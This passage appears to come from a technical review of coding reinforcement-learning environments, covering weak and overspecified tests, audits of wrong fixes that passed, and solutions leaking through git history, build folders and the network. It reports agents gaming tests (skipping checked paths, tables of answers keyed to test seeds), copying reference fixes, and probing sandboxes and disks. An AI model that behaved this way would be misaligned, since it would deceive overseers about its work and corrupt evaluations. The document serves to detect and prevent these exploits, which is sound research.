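False accepts come from weak tests, which leave part of the required behaviour unchecked. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) describes a fix that passed the tests although it loaded only 400 of a program's 589 lexers (components that split source code into tokens).

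False rejects often come from overspecified tests, which require a detail that the problem statement leaves open. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (Aggarwal and Hu, 2026) gives an example from Django. A user reported that a date widget crashed when it received a very large year. The hidden test requires the widget to return exactly "0-0-0" for such input, but that value does not appear in the user's report. A fix that returned the submitted values, as the widget already does for other invalid dates, would stop the crash but still fail the test.

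An underspecified statement leaves out something that any solver would need. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* (2026) describes an issue from the plotting library Matplotlib in which someone asks what the parameters `False, 1` are. The code that uses them is available only through external links, which the agent cannot open.

Overspecified tests and underspecified statements can be hard to tell apart, since in both cases the tests require something that the statement omits. In *Arctic-SWE*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) add the missing requirement to the statement if it is behaviour that a user would notice. If it is a detail of how the reference fix was written, they treat the tests as overspecified, because adding the detail to the statement would ask for a copy of one particular solution instead of just a bug fix.

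The number of wrong fixes that get through depends on the agent as well as on the tests. Suppose a share c of an agent's attempts are correct, and the tests accept a share a of the wrong attempts and reject a share r of the correct ones. The share of passing attempts that are wrong is then

w = a(1 − c) / (a(1 − c) + (1 − r)c)

If the tests accept 5% of wrong solutions and reject no correct ones, about 10% of the accepted solutions are wrong for an agent that is right 30% of the time, but only about 1% for an agent that is right 80% of the time. The share of accepted solutions that are wrong, measured with one agent, therefore may not hold for another.

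### Wrong fixes in training data

Rajan's audit, first published in June 2026 and revised in November, looked for false accepts in the 5,016 successful trajectories on which Yang and colleagues had fine-tuned their SWE-smith model. Rajan recovered the submitted fix from 3,973 of them and set aside 280 that matched the reference fix. From the rest, Rajan took one fix per task in 12 repositories.

For each task, a language model then wrote a script that called the changed code with several inputs and marked which inputs the issue described. Rajan ran the script on the reference fix and on the submitted fix, and obtained a result for 873 submissions. Of these, 530 (60.7%) behaved differently from the reference fix on at least one input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on an input that the issue described.

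Two correct fixes may behave differently, for example by returning the same items in a different order. Claude Opus 5.5 therefore reviewed the 169 cases and judged 60 wrong (6.9% of the 873 fixes), 91 harmless and 18 unclear.

Rajan repeated the procedure on R2E-Gym's training data and, with stricter rules for calling a fix wrong, on Open-SWE-Traces, a collection by NVIDIA of attempts at SWE-rebench V2 tasks:

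| Tasks | Fixes with a result | Differ on a case in the issue | Judged wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-smith | 873 | 19.4% | 6.9% |
| R2E-Gym | 485 | 16.7% | 5.4% |
| SWE-rebench V2 | 384 | not reported | 2.3% |

Some wrong fixes look like deliberate attempts to pass the tests without solving the task. One skips the exact path the test checks. Another checks for the random seeds the test uses and returns answers from a stored table. SWE-smith leaves its tests in the repository, so the agent could read them. Other wrong fixes look like ordinary mistakes, such as an R2E-Gym fix that sets a cookie for every subdomain when the caller asked for the opposite. For two of the nine wrong fixes in SWE-rebench V2, the tests covered only unrelated work from the same pull request, so a fix that ignored the issue passed.

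These percentages are rough. All the reviewers were language models, and no person labelled any cases. The first model judged 60 SWE-smith fixes wrong. A second model, which did not see those verdicts, agreed on 56 of them and judged another 32 wrong. The SWE-smith rate is 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if either is enough. The 12 SWE-smith repositories and five R2E-Gym repositories were not random samples. Leaving out fixes identical to the reference also raises the rate slightly, because those fixes passed and were correct.

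The 2.3% is not directly comparable with the other two rates, so the table doesn't show that SWE-rebench V2 has better tests than SWE-smith. For the 2.3%, Rajan sampled attempts across 229 repositories, in proportion to each repository's number of successful attempts, and counted a fix as wrong only if two models and a stricter final review all agreed. Including eight further cases that only one model called wrong would raise the rate to 4.4%. The agents that made the attempts also differed.

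### How many tasks would accept a wrong fix

A test can have a gap that no agent has yet exploited. To look for such gaps, Rajan asked models to write wrong patches that would pass the tests of 49 SWE-bench Verified tasks. The models saw the issue, the fail-to-pass tests and the beginning of the reference fix, which they had to avoid copying. For 22.4% of the tasks, Claude Sonnet 4 found a passing patch that behaved differently from the reference fix. Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one for 57.8%, averaged over three runs. One patch changed the program's behaviour only when one of two particular tests called it.

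Some of these patches may be valid alternatives. Counting only differences on inputs from the issue lowers the rates to 8.2% and 21.8%. Comparing patches with the reference fix is still essential, because a patch written as an exploit can be correct. When Sonnet 5.5 could not see the reference fix, 31% of its passing "exploits" were the reference fix itself.

Liu and colleagues ran a much larger search for gaps, covering 17,861 tasks from R2E-Gym, SWE-rebench V2 and Scale-SWE that had all passed the usual check before and after the reference fix. For each task, a model wrote plausible but wrong fixes based on the issue alone, and correct fixes that worked differently from the reference. The pipeline then graded them exactly as it would during training. The tests accepted a wrong fix in 30.0% of tasks, and the model classed the tests as too restrictive in another 17.6%. Weak tests were the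 main fault in Scale-SWE, while in SWE-rebench V2 overly restrictive tests were slightly more common than weak ones.

Even if 30% of tasks have gaps in their tests, wrong fixes may make up only a few per cent of the training data, because most agents try to solve the task instead of looking for gaps. On the DeepSWE 1.1 benchmark (not the training run of the same name), Rajan found an exploitable gap in 9 of 112 tasks, but judged only 12 of 1,344 passing leaderboard patches wrong (0.9%). Reinforcement learning could raise the share of wrong fixes towards the share of tasks with gaps, since it rewards any patch that passes the tests.

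The measured rate of wrong fixes also depends on how a wrong fix is defined. Rajan counts a fix as wrong only if it demonstrably behaves differently on a stated requirement and several model reviews find it wrong, so the 0.9% is a lower bound. As Rajan notes, another audit, *TestJack*, rejected 43.5% of passing attempts on DeepSWE. It used different models and attempts, but the gap probably also reflects different standards of proof.

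### Correct fixes that fail

A wrong fix that passes shows that a test is weak. False rejects are harder to prove, because a fix that fails may simply be wrong.

SWE-rebench V2 labels tasks that may have this problem. A language model marks each task as clean or flags one or more faults, such as tests that require names missing from the statement or a statement that relies on an external page. Badertdinov and colleagues compared clean and flagged tasks with similar languages and fix sizes. Gemini 3 Flash solved 34% of the clean tasks and 4% of the flagged ones within three attempts. The other four models solved 26% to 34% of the clean tasks and 4% to 8% of the flagged ones.

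The labels clearly identify tasks that agents fail, but flagged tasks may also be harder in ways that the number of changed lines does not reflect. One label covers fixes that solve the issue but break something else, and Badertdinov and colleagues point out that such fixes often deserve to fail.

Aggarwal and Hu tested more directly whether overspecified tests cause failures. They asked Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol whether every reasonable correct fix would pass a task's fail-to-pass tests. They gave the models the task statement and the tests but not the reference fix. They counted a task as overspecified only if both models answered no.

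On 206 tasks with known answers, this method caught 89% of the overspecified tasks and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. It flagged 23% of SWE-bench Verified and 35% of the public tasks in SWE-bench Pro. If its error rates were the same on SWE-bench Verified, the misses and false flags would nearly cancel out, and the true share would also be about 23%. But the 206 tasks were mostly clear cases, and the sound ones all came from SWE-bench Verified, so the figure for SWE-bench Pro is less certain.

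The 30 best submissions to SWE-bench Verified solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the others. To find out why, Aggarwal and Hu had a model loosen the flagged tests and then regraded 2,186 patches that had failed only the fail-to-pass tests. With the looser tests, 61% of these patches passed.

Looser tests will let more patches through even if the original tests were fair. As a control, Aggarwal and Hu had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, and 29% of the failed patches then passed. Most of those patches came from five tasks. In four of the five, the patches that Aggarwal and Hu inspected fixed the reported case but missed a related one. Some of the patches in the 61% are probably wrong in the same way, so that figure is an upper limit on the correct fixes that the original tests rejected. The gap between 61% and 29% still suggests that overspecified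 tests cause many failures.

Dobrovolskii and colleagues found a similar effect in the languages of Longtail-SWE. They took 63 tasks whose tests had changed during repair but whose statements had not, and graded the same Claude Opus 5.5 patches with both sets of tests. The pass rate was 29.1% with the original tests and 67.2% with the repaired ones.

### Language models as checkers

How well language models can check tasks depends on the question, the model and whether anyone runs the code.

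To choose SWE-rebench V2's filter for unclear statements, Badertdinov and colleagues tested models against human labels from SWE-bench. When three models all had to agree that a statement was unclear, 88% of the statements they flagged were unclear according to the human labels (precision), but they found only 6% of the unclear statements (recall).

The filter in the actual pipeline probably catches more unclear statements. It uses a newer prompt and removes a task if even one model flags it. It removed 20% of the tasks, whereas a filter with a precision of 0.88 and a recall of 0.06 would have removed only about 3% of the SWE-bench tasks. Badertdinov and colleagues don't report the accuracy of the new prompt and this removal rule together, but a single model with the new prompt had a recall of only 0.10, so many unclear statements probably remain.

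Judging tests can be even harder. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* measured how well three cheaper models matched human labels on whether a task's tests were adequate. With a simple prompt, the models' F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, were 10% to 13% on Python tasks. With lessons drawn from past human decisions, the scores rose to 73% to 79% on Python tasks but reached only 35% to 40% in other languages.

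Reading more of the project may not help an agent judge whether a test is fair. For example, a Django issue asked the developers to mark a template filter as deprecated, and the hidden test required a warning with exact wording that the issue did not give. Two coding agents searched the repository, found other tests that required exact warnings, and wrongly concluded that this test was fair. The project did have that convention, but no solver could have guessed the wording from it.

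*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026) also found that models judge a task's instructions better than they judge its tests. Given examples and the reference fix, the best judge had an F1 score of 91% on whether the instructions were clear and 81% on whether the tests matched them.

Aggarwal and Hu's better results came from stronger models, a narrower question and clearer cases. Human reviewers struggle with harder cases too. Two engineers who assessed 65 Longtail-SWE candidate tasks disagreed on 25, and their agreement was only slightly better than chance (a kappa of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). They later decided that 21 of the 25 disputed tasks were faulty. They had usually disagreed on these because one of them had missed a defect.

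Dobrovolskii and colleagues used the engineers' final verdicts to test a group of three model judges. The group caught 49 of the 51 faulty tasks but accepted only 7 of the 14 sound ones. In another of their results, a single judge found fault with 328 of 364 tasks built by the SWE-rebench V2 method. Many of those tasks probably do have a defect by a strict standard, but some may be sound, given that the group of judges rejected half of the sound tasks it saw.

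Models make different mistakes when they write new tests. Rajan asked a model to write tests that would block known exploits, then ran them on the reference fix, which is known to be correct. Of the 105 tests that gave a clear result, 65 (61.9%) rejected it. One test expected a function to decode HTML characters when its purpose is to encode them. Others had a wrong import or an invalid function call.

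Another model then judged whether each new test blocked its exploit. Of its positive verdicts, 61 could be checked by running the tests, and 30 of those were wrong. In 14 cases the test failed on the reference fix, and in 16 it passed on both the reference fix and the exploit, so it did not block the exploit. Even after Rajan removed tests that failed on the reference fix, the judge was wrong in 16 of 42 cases. In the run without that filter, it classified seven of eight tasks as repaired, but only one was.

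### Repairs that use execution

Rajan's later repair procedure relies on execution instead of the judge's verdict. A model writes a test aimed at one wrong fix, and the pipeline keeps the test only if it passes on the reference fix and fails on the wrong one. Rajan applied this to 324 wrong fixes from the SWE-smith trajectories (60 from the original sample and 264 from a second search). It produced a working test for 290 of them (90%), and for all nine wrong fixes found in Open-SWE-Traces.

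This result is much better than the earlier experiment's, but the standard was also different. The earlier experiment counted a task as repaired only if the new tests blocked every known exploit. Here, each of the 290 new tests has to block only one wrong fix, so others may still pass. Rajan found exploitable gaps of this kind in 23 of 100 tasks sampled from SWE-bench Pro V2, even after engineers had spent 404 hours on the benchmark. One exploit was a table of the 16 queries that the tests used.

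A new test may also be too strict, rejecting correct solutions that differ from the reference fix. Running the test on the reference fix alone can't reveal this. Liu and colleagues therefore require every added check to follow from the issue or from the software's established public behaviour. Under this rule, they strengthened the tests for 4,909 (92%) of the 5,351 tasks that had weak tests.

Loosening a test can make it accept wrong solutions. One of Aggarwal and Hu's relaxed tests, for the code checker Pylint, accepts any absolute path that contains the program's name, including a wrong one such as `/tmp/pylint`. Ideally, a procedure for repairing tests should run them on both wrong fixes and several different correct ones, as Liu and colleagues did when they looked for faults.

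### When the reference fix is the worse answer

All these checks rely on the reference fix being correct. In 15 of the SWE-smith cases that Rajan's reviewer called harmless, the agent's patch followed the issue more closely than the reference fix did.

For example, suppose SWE-smith removes the date library's check that rejects 30 February. A model then writes an issue that specifies an error message naming the month, although the original message was just "invalid date". One agent restores the check and adds the month to the message, as specified. The patch passes because the existing test checks only that an error occurs.

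Comparing this patch with the reference fix would reveal a difference on a case that the issue describes. If a reviewer mistook the difference for an error, the repair procedure could add a test that requires the words "invalid date". That test would meet both conditions for a valid repair, because it would pass on the reference fix and fail on the agent's patch, but it would penalise the agent for doing what the issue asked.

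Running two programs can show that they differ but not which one is right, so execution can't resolve this. The problem statement is the fairer standard for the agent, because the agent never sees the reference fix. But if the reference fix doesn't satisfy the statement, there is no longer proof that the task can be solved, and its tests may also be wrong.

Liu and colleagues rejected 926 tasks (5.2%) because the reference fix did not resolve the issue. Dobrovolskii and colleagues also discard tasks with faulty reference fixes. Rewriting the statement to match the original code is a reasonable alternative to discarding the task when the bug is invented, since no user asked for the extra behaviour, but for a real issue it would change what the user asked for.

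### Do faulty tasks harm training?

In the earlier GRPO example, two of eight attempts at a task passed, and each scored +1.73. If weak tests also accept two wrong attempts, all four passing attempts score +1. Training then reinforces the wrong attempts as strongly as the correct ones.

False rejects usually do less damage than false accepts. If the tests reject every correct fix, the model learns nothing from the task, although the developers still pay for the attempts. If the tests accept only some, training favours fixes that match arbitrary details of the reference fix.

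The best direct evidence on weak tests comes from Liu and colleagues, who trained a 4-billion-parameter model twice on the same 4,889 tasks, once with the original tests and once with strengthened ones. The model trained with the stronger tests solved 59.1% of a 483-task subset of SWE-bench Verified after 200 training steps, while the one trained with the original tests never exceeded 55.5% in 350 steps.

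The model appeared to learn the training tasks faster with the weak tests. By step 250, it passed all eight attempts on 40.9% of those tasks, compared with 29.0% with the stronger tests. Some of the additional passes were probably false accepts, since training with the weak tests did not lead to better results on new tasks.

Most of these comparisons used a single random seed. In related experiments, Liu and colleagues treat differences below about two points as noise, so a gap of 3.6 points is probably real but not precisely measured. Every task in the comparison was also chosen because its tests were weak. Strengthening the tests would probably help less in an ordinary collection, where perhaps 30% of tasks have weak tests.

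A preregistered study, in which the researcher fixed the analysis before seeing the results, found a much smaller effect. As Rajan reports, Zhang's *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) compared reinforcement learning with and without naturally occurring false accepts on MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and results on held-out problems differed by only 0.20 points. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a short exercise leaves less room for a partial fix than a change to a whole repository, and the effect also depends on how often wrong attempts pass because of gaps in the tests.

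Removing faulty tasks can also help. *Well-Specified and Well-Tested?* reports that a model fine-tuned on 2,309 successful trajectories from SWE-rebench solved 54.4% of SWE-bench Verified. A model fine-tuned on the 1,087 trajectories left after filtering out tasks with unclear statements or inadequate tests solved 66.2%. Five other filters gave scores between 51.0% and 57.8%, so the benefit depends heavily on the filter. The comparison also lacks a random subset of the same size, and the successful filter may have changed the mix of tasks in other useful ways.

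The gains were less uniform in *The Verification Horizon*, where filtering improved reinforcement learning results on SWE-bench Pro and a multilingual benchmark but made little difference on SWE-bench Verified.

Faulty tasks don't prevent a model from learning. Liu and colleagues raised their model's score from 47.4% to 62.0% by training on R2E-Gym tasks with the original statements and tests. Training on a larger, checked collection produced a score of 65.0%, though some training settings also differed. For a developer who only wants a higher benchmark score, a better training method may therefore matter more than perfect tests.

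Benchmark scores may not reveal a more serious harm. Rajan cites research in which models that learned to exploit coding tests later misbehaved in other settings. A model could learn to recognise tests and treat them as special cases while its average score kept rising. None of these training comparisons measured whether that happened.

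## Solutions left inside the environment

Solution leakage is a flaw in a task's environment that lets an agent recover the reference fix or the hidden tests, either from the environment itself or from the network. In the date library, for example, an agent might find the maintainer's leap-year rule in the project's version history and paste it into `parse_date`. The tests should accept this fix because it is correct, so better tests cannot catch the copying. Rewarding the agent for this trains it to look for published answers instead of working out the fix.

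### What each construction method leaves behind

A pipeline that injects a bug into working code can leave the solution in Git, the program that records the repository's history. If the pipeline breaks `parse_date` without committing the change, `git diff`, which compares the current files with the last commit, shows the bug, and a second command restores the original file. Committing the broken code hides the change from `git diff` but leaves the working version in the previous commit. The safest course is to start a new history with the broken code as the first commit.

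For a mined task, the answer is in a later commit. Pipelines often copy the whole repository and then return its files to the base commit, which leaves the later commits in place. Liu and colleagues report that the main branch in such images is typically thousands of commits ahead, so listing all commits leads to the fix, even offline. Deleting the branch does not delete its commits. Gui (2026) explains in *Coding or Cheating?* that git keeps commits that no branch or tag points to until a clean-up removes them, and by default the clean-up leaves recent ones.

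Installation can leave further copies of the solution. If a pipeline installs the date library with the leap-year rule in place and removes the rule afterwards, the build folder or the installed package may still contain the correct function. *Maco-RL* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes models that recovered code from build folders, duplicate source folders, package archives and caches. *MiMo-V2.6* (2026), Xiaomi's report on its models of that name, adds build logs, leftover patches and compiled files to what a builder should delete.

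### The Avalon-M1 audit

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, looked for such faults while training teams of agents at the company General Reasoning. They used 147 environments, each a collection of tasks with its own grader, including 48 for software. Every one to three days, they automatically searched between 10,000 and 100,000 attempts for warning signs such as commands that reached past the base commit, downloads from code-hosting sites, and feedback text that resembled a reference answer. They also reconstructed the three best submissions in each environment to see what the code did, and confirmed every finding in the raw logs before changing anything.

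In 60 environments, the agent received some form of the reference answer. Most often it arrived in the feedback on a submission, in data attached to a tool's output or in an error message. At least 12 of the 60 were outside software, so the figure is not a rate for coding tasks. A separate category, with 14 environments, covers solutions that agents could recover from files, version history or the network. Several well-known collections had faults of one kind or the other:

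| Collection | Fault |
|---|---|
| SWE-smith | the bug was an uncommitted change |
| SWE-Gym and OpenSWE | the history included the later fix |
| SWE-rebench V2 | feedback named the hidden tests, and agents could download fixes |
| MiMo coding tasks | 519 of 2,698 had the solution on the main branch |

These faults are in the environments as General Reasoning ran them. Some, such as the test names in the feedback, may come from the software that served the tasks rather than from the published data.

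When one route to the solution was closed, agents often used another. After Zarov and colleagues removed the later commits from OpenSWE, agents in 24 of 66 attempts fetched the repository or the pull request from GitHub. Those attempts earned an average reward of 0.58, compared with 0.05 for the rest, and accounted for about 87% of the total reward. In SWE-rebench V2, 11 of the 19 attempts with full reward relied on downloads.

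By the end of the run, the team had merged 305 fixes across 114 environments. They had also audited the environments before training, but they discovered many kinds of fault only when the model exploited them.

### How much leaks raise scores

Liu and colleagues ran Qwen3.8-27B on SWE-bench Pro with and without leaks, with 60 attempts in each condition. The model solved 50.0% when the later history was removed and the network was blocked. It solved 65.0% when both were available, and 19 of its 39 successes in that condition exploited a leak. The model found the fix in the history in 17 attempts, read the reference tests in 13, and fetched source code over the network in 7, and some attempts used several of these routes.

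The other 20 successes did not depend on leaks, but the model solved 30 tasks when it had to work them out itself. It could therefore probably have solved about half of the 19 without copying. The 15-point difference has a margin of error of about 17 points because there were so few attempts, but the evidence of copying comes directly from the trajectories.

A larger audit at Cursor, which makes a code editor, had similar results. Jain's *Reward hacking is swamping model intelligence gains* reports that Claude Opus 4.8 retrieved the fix in 63% of its successes on SWE-bench Pro. When Cursor closed both routes, the model's score fell from 87.1% to 73.0%. It would have fallen to about 32% if the model could not have solved any of the tasks where it retrieved the fix on its own. The share of copied successes therefore overstates how much a leak raises the score. The effect also varies by model.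 The score of Cursor's own model fell further, from 74.7% to 54.0%.

Leaks do more damage in training than in evaluation, because rewarding a copied solution makes the model more likely to copy again. Developers can rerun a benchmark after closing a leak, but they have to retrain a model that has learned to copy. Liu and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter model without removing the git history after the base commit. The share of attempts that used a git command to reach past that commit rose from about 5% at step 10 to 99% by step 200. A model of the same size without such training rarely exploited the leaks in SWE-bench Pro, so a low rate at the start doesn't mean it will stay low. In one early run on their feature-writing tasks, Zhang and colleagues found copying in 12.33% of all attempts but in 42.84% of those that earned a reward.

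### Searching when there is nothing to find

Gui tested whether models still look for answers in an environment that contains none. The 20 tasks came from the Linux kernel, FFmpeg (a video tool) and LLVM (a compiler project). Gui removed later commits, blocked the network and let the agents read files but not change them. Eight models from five Chinese developers attempted each task three times, with Claude Opus 4.8 as a baseline.

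Gui sorts the attempts to find an answer into three levels of severity. The mildest is searching branches for later commits. The next is reading git's internal storage for commits that no branch points to. The most severe is searching the rest of the disk for a newer copy of the code or the tests, or probing the sandbox. Nearly all of the eight models made such attempts, and at least one model did so on 18 of the 20 tasks. A DeepSeek model working on a Linux networking bug guessed that it was in a benchmark and that the fix might still be in the repository. It searched the history, the network and the disk before giving up and writing its own plan.

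The classification is debatable, however. Gui flagged Claude Opus 4.8 on a single task, a build failure in FFmpeg, but concedes that inspecting installed packages is a normal part of fixing a build. Other entries could also reflect normal work, since listing the folders that hold system headers is rated at the most severe level. The results also show only whether a behaviour occurred in any of three runs, not how often.

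Gui argues that the models learned this habit in training environments that leaked solutions. The experiment doesn't test this because it doesn't compare training methods. However, Liu and colleagues' 9-billion-parameter model shows that training can produce such a habit.

In *The Verification Horizon*, the Qwen Team removed later commits and disabled the network for tasks that did not need it. The model still searched the commit history in 21.11% of training attempts, but those attempts passed slightly less often than average (56.55% against 59.99%), so removing the later commits had eliminated most of the advantage of searching. In 4.32% of attempts, the model retrieved a published solution by some remaining route, and 72.34% of these attempts passed.

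### Remedies and their limits

To trim the history, Liu and colleagues detach the files from their branch, delete all branches and tags, remove links to other copies of the repository, clear git's record of earlier positions and then delete every commit that is no longer reachable. Any of these operations can fail without stopping the run. In one earlier run, they discovered only after 240 training steps that the history had not been trimmed. They now confirm that no branches, tags or links remain. Cursor instead replaces the history with a single new commit and restores the original for grading. This is simpler to check, but the agent also loses the older commits, which developers use to find out why code looks as it does. *MiMo-V2.6* describes keeping everything up to the base commit.

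Network restrictions have to work from outside the container, because an agent can change any settings inside it. Blocking all network access is safest, but some tasks need to download packages, and a package registry can contain the answer. An agent fixing the date library could install a later release and read the corrected function. Zarov and colleagues therefore set rules for individual addresses and types of request. For Go tasks, they allow access to the public package server but block every path to the task's project and to copies of it under other names. Their stricter rules take effect after setup and before the agent's first command.

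Blocking internet access can also make valid tasks impossible to grade. Liu and colleagues dropped nine of the 500 SWE-bench Verified tasks because their tests contact outside websites, so even the reference fix failed without a connection.

Hidden tests are easier to protect. Zarov and colleagues copy them into a randomly named folder when the agent submits its work, and delete them afterwards. Grading in a separate container also stops the agent from tampering with the programs that run the tests. In one of their environments, the agent could have changed the test result, because the test program read it from a file that the agent could write to. Neither measure prevents copying, because a fix taken from GitHub or a table of memorised answers built into the submission works just as well in a clean container.

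For MiMo-V2.6, Xiaomi used a "hack agent" to look for leaks before training. The agent received examples of known shortcuts, tried them in each environment and searched for new ones. The developers closed the shortcuts it found and reran the agent until it could no longer exploit any environment. It found many shortcuts that they had not seen in earlier training runs.

Such a search can only show that one agent found nothing. Zarov and colleagues found solutions in 519 MiMo tasks, which suggests that the cleaning was incomplete, at least in the version they used. Gui also cites an article by the testing company Vals AI whose title puts the share of leaking MiMo tasks at two thirds. Xiaomi also audited trajectories throughout training and gave no reward to any attempt that it confirmed had used a leaked answer. The confirmed share stayed below 2%, not counting any copying that the audits missed.

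The Qwen Team used a monitor in the same way. It checks each trajectory for signs such as opening the original pull request, and training then penalises the text that produced them. Reviewers regularly examine new trajectories and add any new shortcuts to the monitor's list. The table gives average results on three versions of SWE-bench:

| Outcome | Without monitor | With monitor |
|---|---|---|
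| Passed, not flagged | 40.22% | 60.53% |
| Passed, flagged | 28.57% | 0.56% |
| All passes | 68.79% | 61.09% |

The ordinary pass rate fell by almost eight points, while the rate of unflagged passes rose by 20. A developer who looked only at test results would have preferred the model that copied more. However, the same monitor was used to train and evaluate the model, so some of the improvement could come from shortcuts that the monitor does not detect.

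None of these measures removes what a model remembers. Its training data probably includes many popular repositories and their later versions. Gui counts recalling a fix from memory as honest work, since the model had the knowledge before the task began, but such recall inflates scores much as a leak does.

### When looking upstream is a shortcut

*MiMo-V2.6* describes an agent that had to fix a bug that broke imports on Windows in pytest, a Python testing tool. The agent looked for a more recent fix by installing a newer release and reading the repaired code. Many developers would do the same at work, and might then simply upgrade.

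Copying the fix from a newer release counts as a shortcut here because the task puts the agent in the maintainer's position before that release existed. The training is meant to teach the agent to repair bugs that have no existing fix to copy. A bug report alone does not make it clear to the agent that copying is a shortcut.

Researchers differ on which agent behavior is suspect. Xiaomi counts even a check for newer versions as a warning sign, because it often comes before copying. Gui treats a routine listing of the full history as honest, even if later commits appear in it, and objects only when the agent searches for the fix.

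Punishing every such search could teach a model never to consult the upstream project, which would make it less useful to a developer whose bug already has a published fix. It is better to remove the answer where possible, so that the agent can search freely without finding it. Zarov and colleagues' network rules follow this principle by blocking the task's own code and leaving other packages available.

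If a builder cannot remove the answer, they should tell the agent not to use published fixes, as Xiaomi does. Penalizing an agent that uses one is then fair, because it has ignored a stated rule. Instructions may also work better than barriers alone. Gui cites audits in which models still tried shortcuts when the network was disabled, but tried them less often when prompts named the forbidden sources.

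### Results from early releases

The US standards agency NIST reports that users of SWE-bench Verified found agents searching the repositories' history for later versions of the code. The benchmark's maintainers have since removed the later commits, but old copies of the images remain in use, and Cursor found that it had been using some of them. The SWE-bench Pro images that Liu and colleagues tested still contained the fixes for the tasks. A score on either benchmark is therefore hard to interpret unless the agent's developers state which images they used and whether the agent had network access.

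A model's score in a sealed test environment is sound even if its training tasks leaked their solutions, because the score measures what the model can do without copying. Cleaner training tasks might still have taught it more. A rising reward during training on leaking tasks is much weaker evidence of ability, because the model may only be getting better at finding answers.

The effect on early fine-tuning data was probably smaller. The SWE-Gym trajectories came from 2024 models, which may have been less inclined to search for leaks. In SWE-smith, an agent that restores the original file submits exactly the reference fix. Only 7% of the fixes that Rajan's audit recovered matched the reference, which puts a rough upper limit on this kind of copying. Some of those fixes were surely written without copying, since many injected bugs have an obvious one-line repair. The limit does not cover agents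 that read the original code and then wrote their own version.

Developers who kept their trajectories can check them for the commands that Zarov and colleagues searched for. This check matters most if they chose tasks by pass rate. In the OpenSWE audit, attempts averaged a reward of about 0.24 overall but 0.05 without downloads. Fu and colleagues chose their OpenSWE training tasks by pass rate. If their agents had similar access, some of those tasks may have qualified because the answer was easy to find.

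## Whether generated tasks are hard enough and useful for training

Papers on task generation use "difficulty" to mean how hard a rater judges a task to be, how much code the fix changes, how often a given agent solves it, or how much an agent can learn from attempting it. These measures often disagree. For example, a wrong leap-year rule in the date library takes one line to fix and looks easy, but agents may rarely find it if the only symptom is a wrong total in a payroll report that calls the library indirectly. If no agent ever finds it, the task is very hard, but agents can't learn from it through reinforcement learning.

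### Ratings and the size of the fix

Yang and colleagues rated the difficulty of SWE-smith's tasks with a language model trained on the 1,699 SWE-bench tasks that developers had screened in 2024. The model labels each task easy, medium or hard, which count as 1, 5 and 9 points. SWE-smith's tasks averaged between 5.27 and 5.72, depending on how the bug was made, compared with 5.01 for SWE-bench and 5.62 for SWE-Gym. Yang and colleagues conclude that their tasks are suitably challenging.

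The gap is small, however. Relabeling 7% to 18% of SWE-bench's tasks from easy to medium would close it, and the rating model mislabels about one task in four. The model was also trained on real issues, so it may be less accurate on invented bugs.

The ratings do predict whether an agent will succeed. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved 58.6% of the SWE-smith tasks rated easy, 41.0% of the medium ones and 17.0% of the hard ones. Within SWE-smith, the size of the edit that caused the bug predicts success as well. Yang and colleagues gave the same model 1,000 tasks from each of four methods:

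| Method | Median lines edited | Successful attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a bug | 3 | 802 |
| Mechanical edit | 5 | 745 |
| Undo a pull request | 14 | 557 |
| Rewrite from the description | 24 | 507 |

The size of a code change is less informative about difficulty across other collections. The two versions of SWE-at-Scale, the model that Chen and colleagues trained on reversed fixes, change an average of 18.8 and 18.5 lines of code. Yet DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a small current model, solved 48.5% of the tasks from the direct version and 33.2% of those from SWE-at-Scale+, which first describes the bug in words.

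### Solve rates across pipelines

Sonwane and colleagues measured difficulty by having three models attempt tasks from several collections. The table combines those results with the same models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, using the same agent program:

| Tasks | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 29.3% | 66.9% | 65.7% |
| R2E-Gym | 32.8% | 63.5% | 68.7% |
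| SWE-smith | 29.4% | 65.9% | 77.5% |
| Bugs an agent introduced on purpose | 13.4% | 54.6% | 67.8% |
| Bugs an agent introduced while adding a feature | 18.5% | 41.4% | 53.4% |

These results don't support the rating model's assessment that SWE-smith is slightly harder than SWE-bench. The two collections were about equally hard for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, but SWE-smith was clearly easier for GPT-5. The accidental bugs were the hardest for Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5, but GPT-4o did worse on the deliberate ones.

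All three models are now old. In October 2026, Chen and colleagues published a similar comparison with four current small models. They made the synthetic bugs in the files that the SWE-bench Verified fixes had changed, so most rows involve the same code. DeepSWE is a separate set of 113 long tasks written by human experts. For the first two kinds of synthetic bug, the table shows those that DeepSeek-V4-Flash made:

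| Tasks | DeepSeek-V4-Flash | GPT-5.4-mini | GLM-5.3-Flash | Qwen3.8-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 91.8% | 69.6% | 94.0% | 97.0% |
| Ask for a bug | 79.9% | 35.8% | 57.8% | 64.0% |
| Rewrite from the description | 67.8% | 25.1% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| Add a feature | 58.6% | 37.9% | 62.1% | 62.1% |
| SWE-at-Scale | 48.5% | 31.7% | 42.2% | 44.4% |
| SWE-at-Scale+ | 33.2% | 16.8% | 35.3% | 37.0% |
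| DeepSWE | 54.4% | 24.3% | 63.4% | 58.7% |

SWE-bench Verified is by far the easiest set for every model, and SWE-at-Scale+ is the hardest. The order in between depends on the solver. DeepSeek-V4-Flash did much better on requested bugs than on DeepSWE, while GLM-5.3-Flash did slightly better on DeepSWE. Chen and colleagues write that both of their versions are harder than all earlier synthetic tasks for every solver, but GPT-5.4-mini solved fewer of the rewrites (25.1%) than of the direct SWE-at-Scale tasks (31.7%). The results for added features are also uncertain because they probably cover only a few dozen tasks, as the percentages are all multiples of 1/29.

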